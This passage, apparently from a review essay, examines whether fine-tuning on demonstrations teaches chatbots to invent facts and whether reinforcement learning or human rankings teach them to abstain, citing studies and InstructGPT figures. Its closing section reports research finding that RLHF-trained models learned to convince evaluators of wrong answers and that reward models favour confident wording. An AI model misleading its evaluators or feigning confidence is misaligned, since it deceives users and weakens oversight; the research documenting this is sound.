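A Princeton study published the same year casts doubt on one part of this account. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) also asked why models trained with DPO judge answers less accurately than ordinary reward models. They proved that a DPO model does not have to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them, contrary to one common explanation. The model's score for an answer is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. The model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one if the correct answer's score is higher by any fixed margin. If that margin is β, the probability of a correct answer need only grow by a factor of about 2.7. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a DPO model that ranks answers perfectly might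 still produce one fewer than three times in a billion.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but computer scientists believe there is no efficient general method for finding them. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a DPO model based on Pythia picked the valid one in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% of an ordinary reward model, but it never produced a valid route itself.

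Their own explanation is that DPO models depend too much on particular words. They trained both kinds of model to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, then paraphrased the statements. The ordinary reward models still chose correctly every time, but the DPO models did so only about 2% of the time. When the subject changed, for instance from general conversation to mathematics, the DPO models did as well as the ordinary reward models or better. This would be surprising if the DPO models' only problem were that writing is harder than judging.

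Razin, Lin and colleagues' account is partly compatible with *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which they do not set out to refute. Swamy and colleagues may be wrong about why ordinary reward models are better judges and still be right that training a judge first helps. The Hamiltonian experiment suggests a reason it helps. A DPO model can satisfy its loss almost perfectly and still be useless at generating answers, much like the offline models in the DeepMind study. Fresh samples reveal this at once because the model has to write answers, which are then scored.

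### Generalisation and forgetting

Training a chatbot on its own fresh answers also seems to help when there are no rankings. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers trained a reward model on demonstrations and then used it to train a chatbot, with better results than ordinary SFT. If these results hold up, part of the benefit usually credited to human preferences comes from scoring the model's own answers, whatever the scores are based on.

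*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning carried over better than SFT to new variants of reasoning tasks, some involving images. The tasks had checkable results, so the rewards did not depend on anyone's taste. This is more direct evidence about SFT than the Pythia experiments provide, but it comes from puzzles and navigation and may not apply to ordinary conversation.

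There is also a plausible reason for on-policy training to cause less forgetting. Suppose a model can solve a problem by two methods, one it uses 20% of the time and one it uses 0.01% of the time. If a demonstrator uses the rare method, SFT must make a very unlikely answer likely. On-policy training would almost always come across the common method first and reinforce it. Making the common method certain changes the model's answers by a KL divergence of 1.6, compared with 9.2 for the rare one. Larger changes are more likely to disturb other abilities, although KL divergence on one problem is only a rough guide to what happens elsewhere.

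On-policy training is no guarantee against forgetting, however, as InstructGPT's early losses in translation and reading comprehension show.

The small changes that protect old abilities also limit what a model can learn. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what a model already does, because the training depends on what the model produces. If a model asked for the capital of Australia never answers "Canberra", raters can reject Sydney, Melbourne and Perth without teaching it the right answer. A demonstration can supply that answer directly.

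## Whether demonstrations teach a chatbot to invent facts

A demonstration that gives Canberra as the capital of Australia may correct a model that would have answered Sydney. But if nothing in the model's earlier training connects Canberra with Australia, training on the demonstration raises the probability of an answer the model had no basis for choosing, and the model may become more likely to give baseless answers to other questions. Goldberg considers this the core reason chatbots need reinforcement learning.

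On this view, demonstrations can cause hallucinations (confident false statements) even when every demonstration is true. The argument applies only to questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as what commonly causes flu. Goldberg excludes creative requests and requests about a supplied text. In this debate, a model "knows" a fact if it tends to give the right answer when asked.

### Demonstrators who know more than the model, or less

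Leo Gao made an early version of the argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Gao argues that imitation teaches a model to act as confidently as the demonstrator, even though the two know different things.

Suppose a doctor writes demonstrations of how to answer patients who ask which antibiotic to take. She checks each patient's record for a penicillin allergy, then recommends amoxicillin to the nine in ten who have none and another drug to the rest. If the training data leaves out the records, a model that fits the demonstrations perfectly will recommend amoxicillin nine times in ten and the other drug the rest of the time, always as firmly as the doctor. It will never ask about allergies, because she never had to.

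Gao gives the general rule in a footnote. If x is what the demonstrator does and h is the information that only the demonstrator has, then

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h), summed over all possible values of h.

Sampling from the left-hand side is the same as drawing a value of h at random, according to how common it is, and then acting as if it were known. The model's probabilities are accurate across many patients, but a patient can't tell from the reply that the value of h was a guess.

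A demonstrator who knows less than the model causes the opposite problem. The model learns to ask questions it doesn't need to, and then to disregard the answers so that its decision is as poor as the demonstrator's. Gao thinks this is usually less dangerous, although it can hide what a model can do. The same model may be overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another. The demonstrator and the model can also differ in skill. People who are good at mental arithmetic seldom use a calculator, and a model that copies this habit will skip the calculator when it needs one.

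In theory, developers could put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt. Gao considers this impractical because people rely on so much unstated information, and a developer who forgets something gets no warning. Reinforcement learning encourages calibration because a model that is too confident or too cautious receives less reward. But Gao warns that the model may exploit mistakes in the reward, and that the usual KL penalty penalizes corrections to the model's confidence as much as any other change.

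### Han Solo and the missing film

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he said that a language model contains a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its original training, and that fine-tuning teaches the model to turn this network into answers. If a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", the fact is probably in the network already, so the model learns to draw its answers from the network.

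Another demonstration might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the correct answer, "Solo". If the original training data never mentioned the film, the demonstration teaches the model to produce a title without any information to base it on. Robin Jia, whose lecture slides credit Schulman's talk, makes the same contrast between the date of the Declaration of Independence, which probably appears many times in a model's training data, and his own birthday, which is probably absent.

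Fact-checkers cannot find this problem by reading the demonstrations, because the answers are correct. The Han Solo question is harmless if a model's training data covers the film, but potentially harmful if the data ends before the film came out. The people who write demonstrations usually do not know which facts a particular model has learned. Schulman added that training on incorrect answers can have the opposite effect and teach a model to withhold information it has.

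Goldberg published his essay the same month and says that it mostly repeats Schulman's argument in more words. When a demonstration contains a fact that the model lacks, he argues, the model may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but helps with nothing else. Or it may generalise, as developers hope it will from every demonstration, and learn to make things up. Developers cannot avoid such demonstrations because they don't know which facts the model has learned. He therefore concludes that "we must use RL training" for questions of this kind.

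Goldberg says that this argument "provably holds", unlike the arguments from varied wordings and negative feedback, but he gives no proof. Whether it holds depends on how neural networks generalise from training on facts they don't know, which only experiments can settle.

Schulman predicted that a small model trained on the answers of a stronger chatbot, as Alpaca was, would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more often, because those answers contain many facts the small model doesn't know. Goldberg agreed, and added that the small model might learn to say "I don't know" about things it knows, when the stronger chatbot didn't know them.

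### How a score can set the boundary

Suppose a scorer gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, an answer earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3.

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, a model gains on average by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. The threshold would be 50% if a wrong answer lost 1 point, and 90% if it lost 9. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing would always be at least as good as abstaining.

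The SFT loss falls whenever the demonstrated answer becomes more probable, whether or not the model had any basis for giving it. An answer to which the model assigns a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, while one at 1% adds 4.61, so training pushes hardest on the answers that the model is least likely to know.

Goldberg suggests a reward like this but warns that it is hard to get right, because a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often. He would first use supervised training to teach the model the phrase. Whether human rankings supply suitable scores is a separate problem, and Schulman himself had doubts about it.

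### Whether a model can tell what it knows

A boundary at 75% is useful only if something inside the model reflects its chance of being right, so that training can connect low confidence with "I don't know". Schulman said that models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. The paper usually cited for this is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They had models estimate the probability that a given answer was correct. They also trained a model to predict whether a language model would know the answer to a question. The training target was the share of the language model's sampled answers that were right.

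In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of a phrase such as "I don't know". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

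The difference between the scores also helped to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In pairs with one of each, the difference was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Those in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the choice. A small program trained to read these components chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own, and it wrongly abstained far less often. The models evidently contained information about when to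 abstain that wasn't fully reflected in their answers.

These tests cover memory only indirectly. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with documents that, by design, didn't contain the answer. A model that recognises such questions may still fail to notice a gap in its own knowledge. All ten models had already been through chat training, so the study can't show whether demonstrations made them too ready to answer.

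Missing knowledge is not the only cause of false answers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families to choose between two similar scientists. Each description fitted both scientists except for one fact, which ruled one of them out. One example prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Einstein and Fermi as the choices. A model may still choose Einstein because so much text connects him with the theory.

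Error rates in the main test ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The same model had often answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. Matching demonstrations to a model's knowledge might not prevent mistakes like these, since the model already has the facts but fails to apply them.

### Teaching PaLM 2 facts it did not know

To test the argument directly, researchers need to know which demonstrations contain facts that a model lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) estimated this for PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", generated from Wikidata, an online database of facts.

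The researchers wrote ten prompts for each question, each with different worked examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and sixteen random samples, giving 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. For instance, when they asked where a place called Benedict was, the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. For 24% of the facts, the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts, and the rest fell between these two groups.

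The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested each copy on new questions at two points in training. The first was when the copy did best on held-back questions, usually after five to ten passes through the data. The second was after fifty passes, when it answered every training question correctly.

At the early point, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the data hardly changed the results. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, its accuracy on new questions fell. The relationship was close to linear. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the dataset that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every tenth that consisted of known facts it had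 learned.

In another experiment, the researchers trained each copy of the model on facts from only one group. The table shows each copy's accuracy on all test questions and on those the base model answered reliably.

| Training facts: how often the base model was right | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Reliably known questions, early stop | Reliably known questions, 50 passes |
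|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, in its most probable answers | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes, in its most probable answers | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training on facts the model did not know made it fail on nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before. The best training set consisted of facts the model got right only some of the time, rather than those it knew most securely. Training on this set improved performance on other facts of that kind without making the model worse on facts it knew well. This suggests that good demonstrations can help a model retrieve facts it only partly knows.

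The damage also spread to seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, though the effect was less than half as large. For example, training a model on locations it did not know could make it worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model probably learned a general behaviour of giving answers that have no basis in what it knows.

This finding differs somewhat from Goldberg's prediction. He argued that a model would make up answers to questions it couldn't answer, but the striking losses here were on questions it could answer. The model learned only from examples that gave an answer, and the researchers counted any wrong reply as a sign of hallucination. Some of those replies may show that the model forgot facts rather than learned to guess.

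Another possible mechanism is that a model gives newly learned answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Sun and colleagues that, after a model learns new facts, the words in the new answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model that has just learned about Hubbard County might then wrongly say that some other place is located there. This could happen even if the model hasn't learned a general willingness to guess.

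Gekhman and colleagues cite two other studies with results consistent with their own. In the first, Ghosal and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. In the second, Lin and colleagues trained a model on text from either a base model or a version of it that could look things up. Training on the looked-up text made the model less factual, presumably because that text contained more facts that were new to it. This supports Schulman's prediction about small models that copy better-informed ones, although the study didn't use a stronger chatbot as the teacher.

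Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, report that fine-tuning on facts cut their model's accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%, and they call this a replication of Gekhman and colleagues' finding. Their result is harder to interpret, because a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that unknown facts caused it. Gekhman and colleagues showed that by comparing different shares of unknown facts in the training data. Ackermann and Emanuilov also promote a rival method, which checks a model's claims against a database.

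### The answer a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing Goldberg's prediction in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, which examines what a model does with questions it can't answer. They propose that when a model can't easily learn the separate answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still lower its loss by learning a blind guess based on what those answers tend to look like, and that it then uses the same guess for unfamiliar questions in general.

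Suppose the answer is B for half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in a dataset and C for the other half. A model that guesses evenly among the four options has an average loss of 1.39. If it guesses evenly between only B and C, the loss falls to 0.69, although the model has learned nothing about the subjects.

The researchers ran this experiment with Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained one copy of the model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the four options. The other copy's training data had the same even spread for familiar questions, but only B or C as the answer to unfamiliar ones. Both copies tended to favour the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even split among all four options, and the second's approached an even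 split between B and C.

They then trained three copies on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They trained the first copy on the correct answer to every question. It gave more wrong answers when the test questions were less familiar, as Schulman and Goldberg would expect. For the second copy, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that response more often when the test questions were less familiar. For the third copy, they used "I don't know" just as often, but on questions chosen at random. It abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar test questions.

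The comparison between the second and third copies bears on Schulman's case for reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, he held that demonstrations can teach a model to express uncertainty but not when to do so. Here they did teach a model when to do so, because the researchers had attached "I don't know" to the right questions. Demonstrations that answer every question do seem to teach a model to invent facts, but the cause is the labels on the unfamiliar questions, not imitation itself.

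### Whether training can supply the missing fact

Some readers objected soon after Goldberg published his post. One argued that Schulman's account makes sense if fine-tuning changes only the last few layers of a model and leaves its stored facts unchanged. When developers update all the weights, fine-tuning is much like the original training, from which models do learn facts. Another reader noted that a demonstration about Han Solo should make "Solo" more probable the next time somebody asks, which would mean the model is learning the answer rather than learning to lie.

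Gekhman and colleagues' experiment supports part of this objection. After fifty passes through the training data, their model answered every training question correctly, including those about facts it hadn't known before, so fine-tuning can teach new facts. But the model learned these facts slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did. Learning the title of the Han Solo film will not help a model name another obscure film, and may make it more likely to invent a title.

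Another objection is that ordinary fine-tuning may stop before it does any harm, because models learn unknown facts slowly. If developers stop training when the model does best on held-back questions, the unknown facts make little difference. But developers don't always stop there. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised models well past the point of lowest loss because human ratings kept rising. The datasets were very different, so this doesn't show that those models learned to invent facts. Gekhman and colleagues also caution that early stopping may work less well when a dataset mixes many tasks, since each may have a different best stopping point.

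They also point out that DPO can have the same problem. If the preferred answers in a fixed dataset contain facts that are new to the model, training on the preferences may introduce those facts too. They did not test this, but the mismatch between writer and model can occur with ranked pairs as well as demonstrations.

### Demonstrations fitted to the model

Goldberg's argument assumes that developers can't find out what a model knows. The strongest reply is that they can estimate it by asking the model each training question and comparing its answers with the correct ones. They can then remove the questions it gets wrong or change their labels. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models matched their fine-tuning examples to what the models had learned in their original training.

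*R-Tuning* (2023) changes the labels. Its main version keeps the correct answers and also trains the model to say how certain it is. Another version trains the model to refuse questions outside its knowledge. The researchers applied the method to base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On sets of unanswerable questions, the refusing version declined to answer very often, while the base models and models with ordinary fine-tuning seldom did. Larger models were generally better at refusing, and were more accurate on the questions they answered.

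Gekhman and colleagues tried the same idea on a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown to the model. When they replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know", the trained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. After long training, that model's accuracy fell to 38.8%, while the model trained to say "I don't know" answered slightly fewer questions but still got 61.8% of them right.

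The share of all test questions that each model got right or wrong makes the trade-off clearer.

| Training labels, at the early stopping point | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The new labels removed about three-fifths of the wrong answers, but also about a sixth of the right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, then over a hundred questions the ordinary model would score −128, the relabelled model −31, and a model that always abstained 0.

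This result partly reflects the threshold the researchers chose. They wrote "I don't know" only for questions the model had failed in all 170 attempts, so they still trained it to answer questions it rarely got right. A developer who wanted a 75% threshold could write "I don't know" for every question the model got right less than 75% of the time. Supervised data can in principle set the same boundary as a reward, although Gekhman and colleagues did not try this.

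The labels depend on a good estimate of what the model knows. In a preliminary comparison, Gekhman and colleagues classed facts as unknown either by repeated sampling or by one of Kadavath and colleagues' measures, the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct. When the two methods classed similar shares of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model later got many more of those questions right under the probability measure than under sampling. Sampling was therefore more reliable here, but classifying the whole dataset took more than 15 million runs of the model, and a different base model would need its own labels.

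### How far learned abstention carries over

The evidence that a model will abstain properly outside its training data is weaker. *R-Tuning*'s high refusal rates on unanswerable questions are encouraging, but a model may recognise an impossible question from its form and still be unable to identify which ordinary facts it lacks. Kang and colleagues tested their relabelled models on new questions from the same collections, so their results show that abstention extends to new facts but leave new kinds of task untested.

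Ackermann and Emanuilov are more pessimistic. They trained a model by *R-Tuning*'s method and found that only 56.7% of its abstentions were justified. They call this barely better than chance and conclude that such models learn turns of phrase instead of the limits of their knowledge. But random abstentions would be justified half the time only if abstaining was the right response to half the test questions. The figure is poor for a system people have to rely on, though one implementation is weak evidence against the whole approach.

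Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations showing that even leading chatbots still often fail to abstain when a question concerns an unknown future, rests on a false premise or lacks necessary context. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably solve the problem. However, the researchers' own program for reading a model's internal signals also worked on benchmarks it had not been trained on. This suggests that the relevant information in those signals is fairly general, even if a model's answering habits are not.

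When the model doesn't know a short answer, the demonstration can say "I don't know" instead. Long answers are harder to adjust, because a biography of a little-known person, for example, may contain some facts that the model knows and others that it doesn't. A demonstration fitted to the model's knowledge would have to include only the facts it knows. Kang and colleagues think such demonstrations would be expensive to collect, so they turned to reinforcement learning.

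Researchers trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and summaries of films and books. An automatic fact-checker that looks claims up in outside sources gave 2 points for each true statement and took off 3 for each false one. It was too slow to score every answer during reinforcement learning, so the researchers trained reward models to imitate its scores. One reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that knew many things Llama did not. It greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects, apparently because it had seen high scores for claims it could not check. This mismatch in knowledge can therefore affect a reward model as well as a chatbot.

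The other reward model learned from Llama's own answers. These contained more false statements when the subject was unfamiliar, so the reward model learned to give such answers low scores.

| Training | True statements in biographies | True statements in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama's answers | 64% | 80% |

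When asked about the old television puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The best RL model described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth. Across both tasks, the RL model made far fewer false statements than the SFT model and at least as many true ones.

### Whether "must" is too strong

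Goldberg was right that ordinary demonstrations can teach a model to answer without knowing, as they did with Kang and colleagues' first TriviaQA model. But his conclusion isn't literally true for short factual questions, because their second model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions through supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to abstain. When Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, their models learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. The models learned to abstain only when an abstention scored 0.

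Goldberg could defend his claim with his broad definition of RL, which requires only a scorer for the model's own answers. To fit demonstrations to what a model knows, developers also have the model answer questions and check its answers against the truth. By his definition, this labelling is already a step towards RL, even though the training that follows is ordinary SFT. His claim is then close to correct, but it means only that developers must find out what a model knows before they can teach it when to abstain, and they can do that without PPO or human rankings.

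His case is stronger for long answers. A score can penalise each false statement without anyone writing an ideal answer for each model, and reinforcement learning keeps testing the model as it changes, while fixed labels go out of date. Kang and colleagues showed that this can work, but they compared reinforcement learning with SFT on ordinary biographies and summaries, which they had not adapted to the model's knowledge. A supervised model trained on its own answers, with the false statements removed, might have closed some of the gap.

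## Whether rankings teach a chatbot to admit ignorance

Llama made fewer false claims in its biographies after reinforcement learning because an automatic checker looked up the claims and deducted points for each false one. Most chatbots have been scored instead by reward models trained on human rankings, and the people who made those rankings often couldn't check the facts. This difference matters because made-up answers will get bad scores only if the scorer can detect them. Goldberg doesn't address the difference. He accepts that a model may start making things up during reinforcement learning, but expects it to get "bad scores for made up answers" in the long run and so learn to rely on what it knows or abstain.

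### A guess against "I don't know"

Suppose a model's guesses are right 30% of the time, and raters compare each guess with "I don't know". The raters notice the mistake in half of the wrong guesses, and they prefer the guess whenever they see no mistake. The guess loses only when it is wrong and the rater notices, which happens in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of comparisons. It wins the other 65%, even though 70% of the guesses are wrong.

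A reward model that fits these choices under the Bradley–Terry formula scores the guess 0.62 higher than "I don't know". If the SFT model gave the two replies equally often and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1, the optimal model guesses 99.8% of the time.

More generally, if the guess is right with probability p and raters catch a share c of errors, the guess wins 1 − c(1 − p) of its comparisons.

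| Errors raters catch | Guess right 10% of the time | Guess right 30% of the time | Guess right 60% of the time | Guessing is favoured when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | wins 55% | wins 65% | wins 80% | 0% |
| 75% | wins 33% | wins 48% | wins 70% | 33% |
| 100% | wins 10% | wins 30% | wins 60% | 50% |

If raters catch only half of the errors, training favours guessing whenever the model has any chance of being right. Even if they catch every error, training favours guessing once the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Neither group of raters could raise that threshold to 75%, as a three-point penalty for wrong answers does.

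Raters may also value modesty, which the example leaves out. Suppose they choose "I don't know" 30% of the time when they find no mistake in the guess. The guess then wins only 45.5% of the time, and the boundary rises from zero to about 43%. But if these raters caught no errors, the guess would win 70% of the time whether or not the model knew the answer, so the rankings would contain no information about when to abstain.

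Raters can reward a chatbot for saying "I don't know" only if that answer is among the ones they compare. If every answer sampled from the model is a guess, they can only reward the better guess.

### What a ranking leaves out

Schulman conceded much of this in the talk where he recommended reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, he said that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but did not effectively measure how much better, more informative or more correct that answer was. A model needs that information to learn when to express uncertainty.

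The difference between the reward model's scores for two answers reflects how often raters agree, not how much the choice matters. If 95% of raters prefer the tidier of two answers, the formula puts the scores 2.9 apart. If one answer contains a dangerous dose and only 60% of raters choose the other, the scores are 0.4 apart. Meta asked its Llama 2 annotators to mark how much better the chosen answer was, which supplies some of the missing information, but a rater who overlooks a mistake can't mark it as serious.

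Long answers are harder to check. Schulman noted that they are rarely wrong throughout and usually mix true and false statements. In an extreme case, a hundred lines of code may contain one error. Other answers are misleading without being strictly false. Raters may lack the information to verify a statement, and he said their approval depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right". His suggestions included chatbots that find and cite sources, which would also give raters something to check. He also suggested using other AI models in training, because people were finding it hard to keep up.

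Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told the raters producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, but reversed that order for the final evaluation. A rater who followed the training instructions could reasonably prefer a useful-looking answer of uncertain accuracy to an honest "I don't know".

### The dispute over InstructGPT

In April 2023 a reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's own results contradicted the argument. In the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the preference-trained models. The figures, combined across model sizes, are in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 blog post introducing InstructGPT.

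| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The paper itself puts InstructGPT's hallucination rate at 21%. By either figure, the preference-trained models invented details more than twice as often as the SFT models, though far less often than GPT-3.

However, Ouyang and colleagues measured closed-domain hallucination. For tasks such as summarizing a supplied text or answering questions about it, raters marked whether the answer added information absent from the text. Goldberg's argument concerns only questions a model must answer from memory. The writer of a demonstration summary works from the same document the model sees, so the model doesn't have to guess at facts only the writer knows. The result is therefore a poor test of his claim, but it does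 contradict the broader claim that demonstrations generally make models hallucinate and RLHF generally reduces hallucination.

Another reader replied that combining the model sizes was misleading. The reader said a chart in the paper's appendix showed the SFT model hallucinating less only at 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with the overall gap of nine percentage points, which a small lead at one size could not produce unless the sizes made up very different shares of the two totals. The reader also counted failures to follow instructions as hallucinations. InstructGPT made fewer of those, but ignoring an instruction is a different fault from inventing a detail.

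Several things may explain why the SFT models added less. Half of the contractors' demonstrations were 18 tokens or fewer, and a short answer has less room for invention. About 27% of the demonstration prompts were closed-domain, compared with 19% of the ranking prompts. The instruction to put helpfulness first may also have led raters to reward extra detail. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

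TruthfulQA is closer to Goldberg's subject because its 817 questions must be answered from memory. Ouyang and colleagues report the share of answers that were true and the share that were both true and informative, as judged by models trained for the purpose. The other shares in the breakdown are calculated from these two by subtraction. The results are for a prompt containing a few sample questions and answers.

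| Parameters | Model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | SFT | 67.6% | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| 1.3 billion | InstructGPT | 70.3% | 1.2% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | SFT | 56.4% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| 6 billion | InstructGPT | 52.4% | 1.2% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | SFT | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| 175 billion | InstructGPT | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |

The largest InstructGPT model gave about two-fifths fewer false answers than the SFT model of the same size, and it almost never gave an uninformative answer, the category that includes "I have no comment". Preference training made the model more truthful here, but not by making it admit ignorance more often.

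The advantage also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest SFT model gave false answers 14.8% of the time, compared with 39.0% for InstructGPT. A version of InstructGPT whose reinforcement learning left out GPT-3's original training text gave false answers 5.6% of the time. With the instruction but no sample questions, InstructGPT again did better than the SFT model, giving false answers 18.5% of the time compared with 33.5%.

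TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Raters already know or can look up many of the answers, so rankings have a good chance of improving the model's responses. The results are weaker evidence about obscure facts, which the model may not have learned and the rater may not know.

### Calibration before and after preference training

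A model's confidence can reflect the limits of its knowledge even when its answers don't mention them. Researchers therefore also measure calibration. A well-calibrated model is correct about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. A common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A model trained with RLHF initially looked poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature, which meant dividing the scores behind the probabilities by 2.5, largely corrected this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also shows calibration worsening after post-training, with the error on a subset of MMLU rising from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

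The reweighting formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, matching their chances of being right. If the reward model scores the first answer just 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, the ideal model gives that answer 92% of the time, though it still has only a 60% chance of being right. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities out again, so Kadavath and colleagues' result suggests that the training had exaggerated the model's confidence more than it had erased the model's information about which answers were likely to be right.

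Users don't usually see these probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked chatbots trained with RLHF to state their confidence as part of their answers. The stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' probabilities. A chatbot with poorly calibrated probabilities may therefore still be able to tell a user how sure it is.

More recent measurements suggest that smaller chatbots still abstain too rarely. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted two open chat models to answer or abstain on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 6.0% of them and got 55.3% wrong. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 32.5% and still got 44.5% wrong. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) added "I don't know" to the options in medical entrance exam questions. Qwen3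 4B chose it 7.3% of the time and a wrong answer 27.3% of the time.

All three models had already been through chat training, which evidently had not made them abstain whenever they were likely to be wrong. But neither study measured the models before and after training on human rankings, so we cannot tell from these figures whether rankings helped or hurt.

### A taste for confident wording

If raters prefer confident answers, preference training may teach a chatbot to sound surer than it should. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty in datasets of human preferences. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models tended to favour answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality.

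Training can also make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people limited time to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, and the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. In the guessing example, raters would then catch a smaller share of errors. If that share fell from 75% to 50%, a guess that is right one time in ten would go from losing most comparisons with "I don't know" to winning 55% of them.

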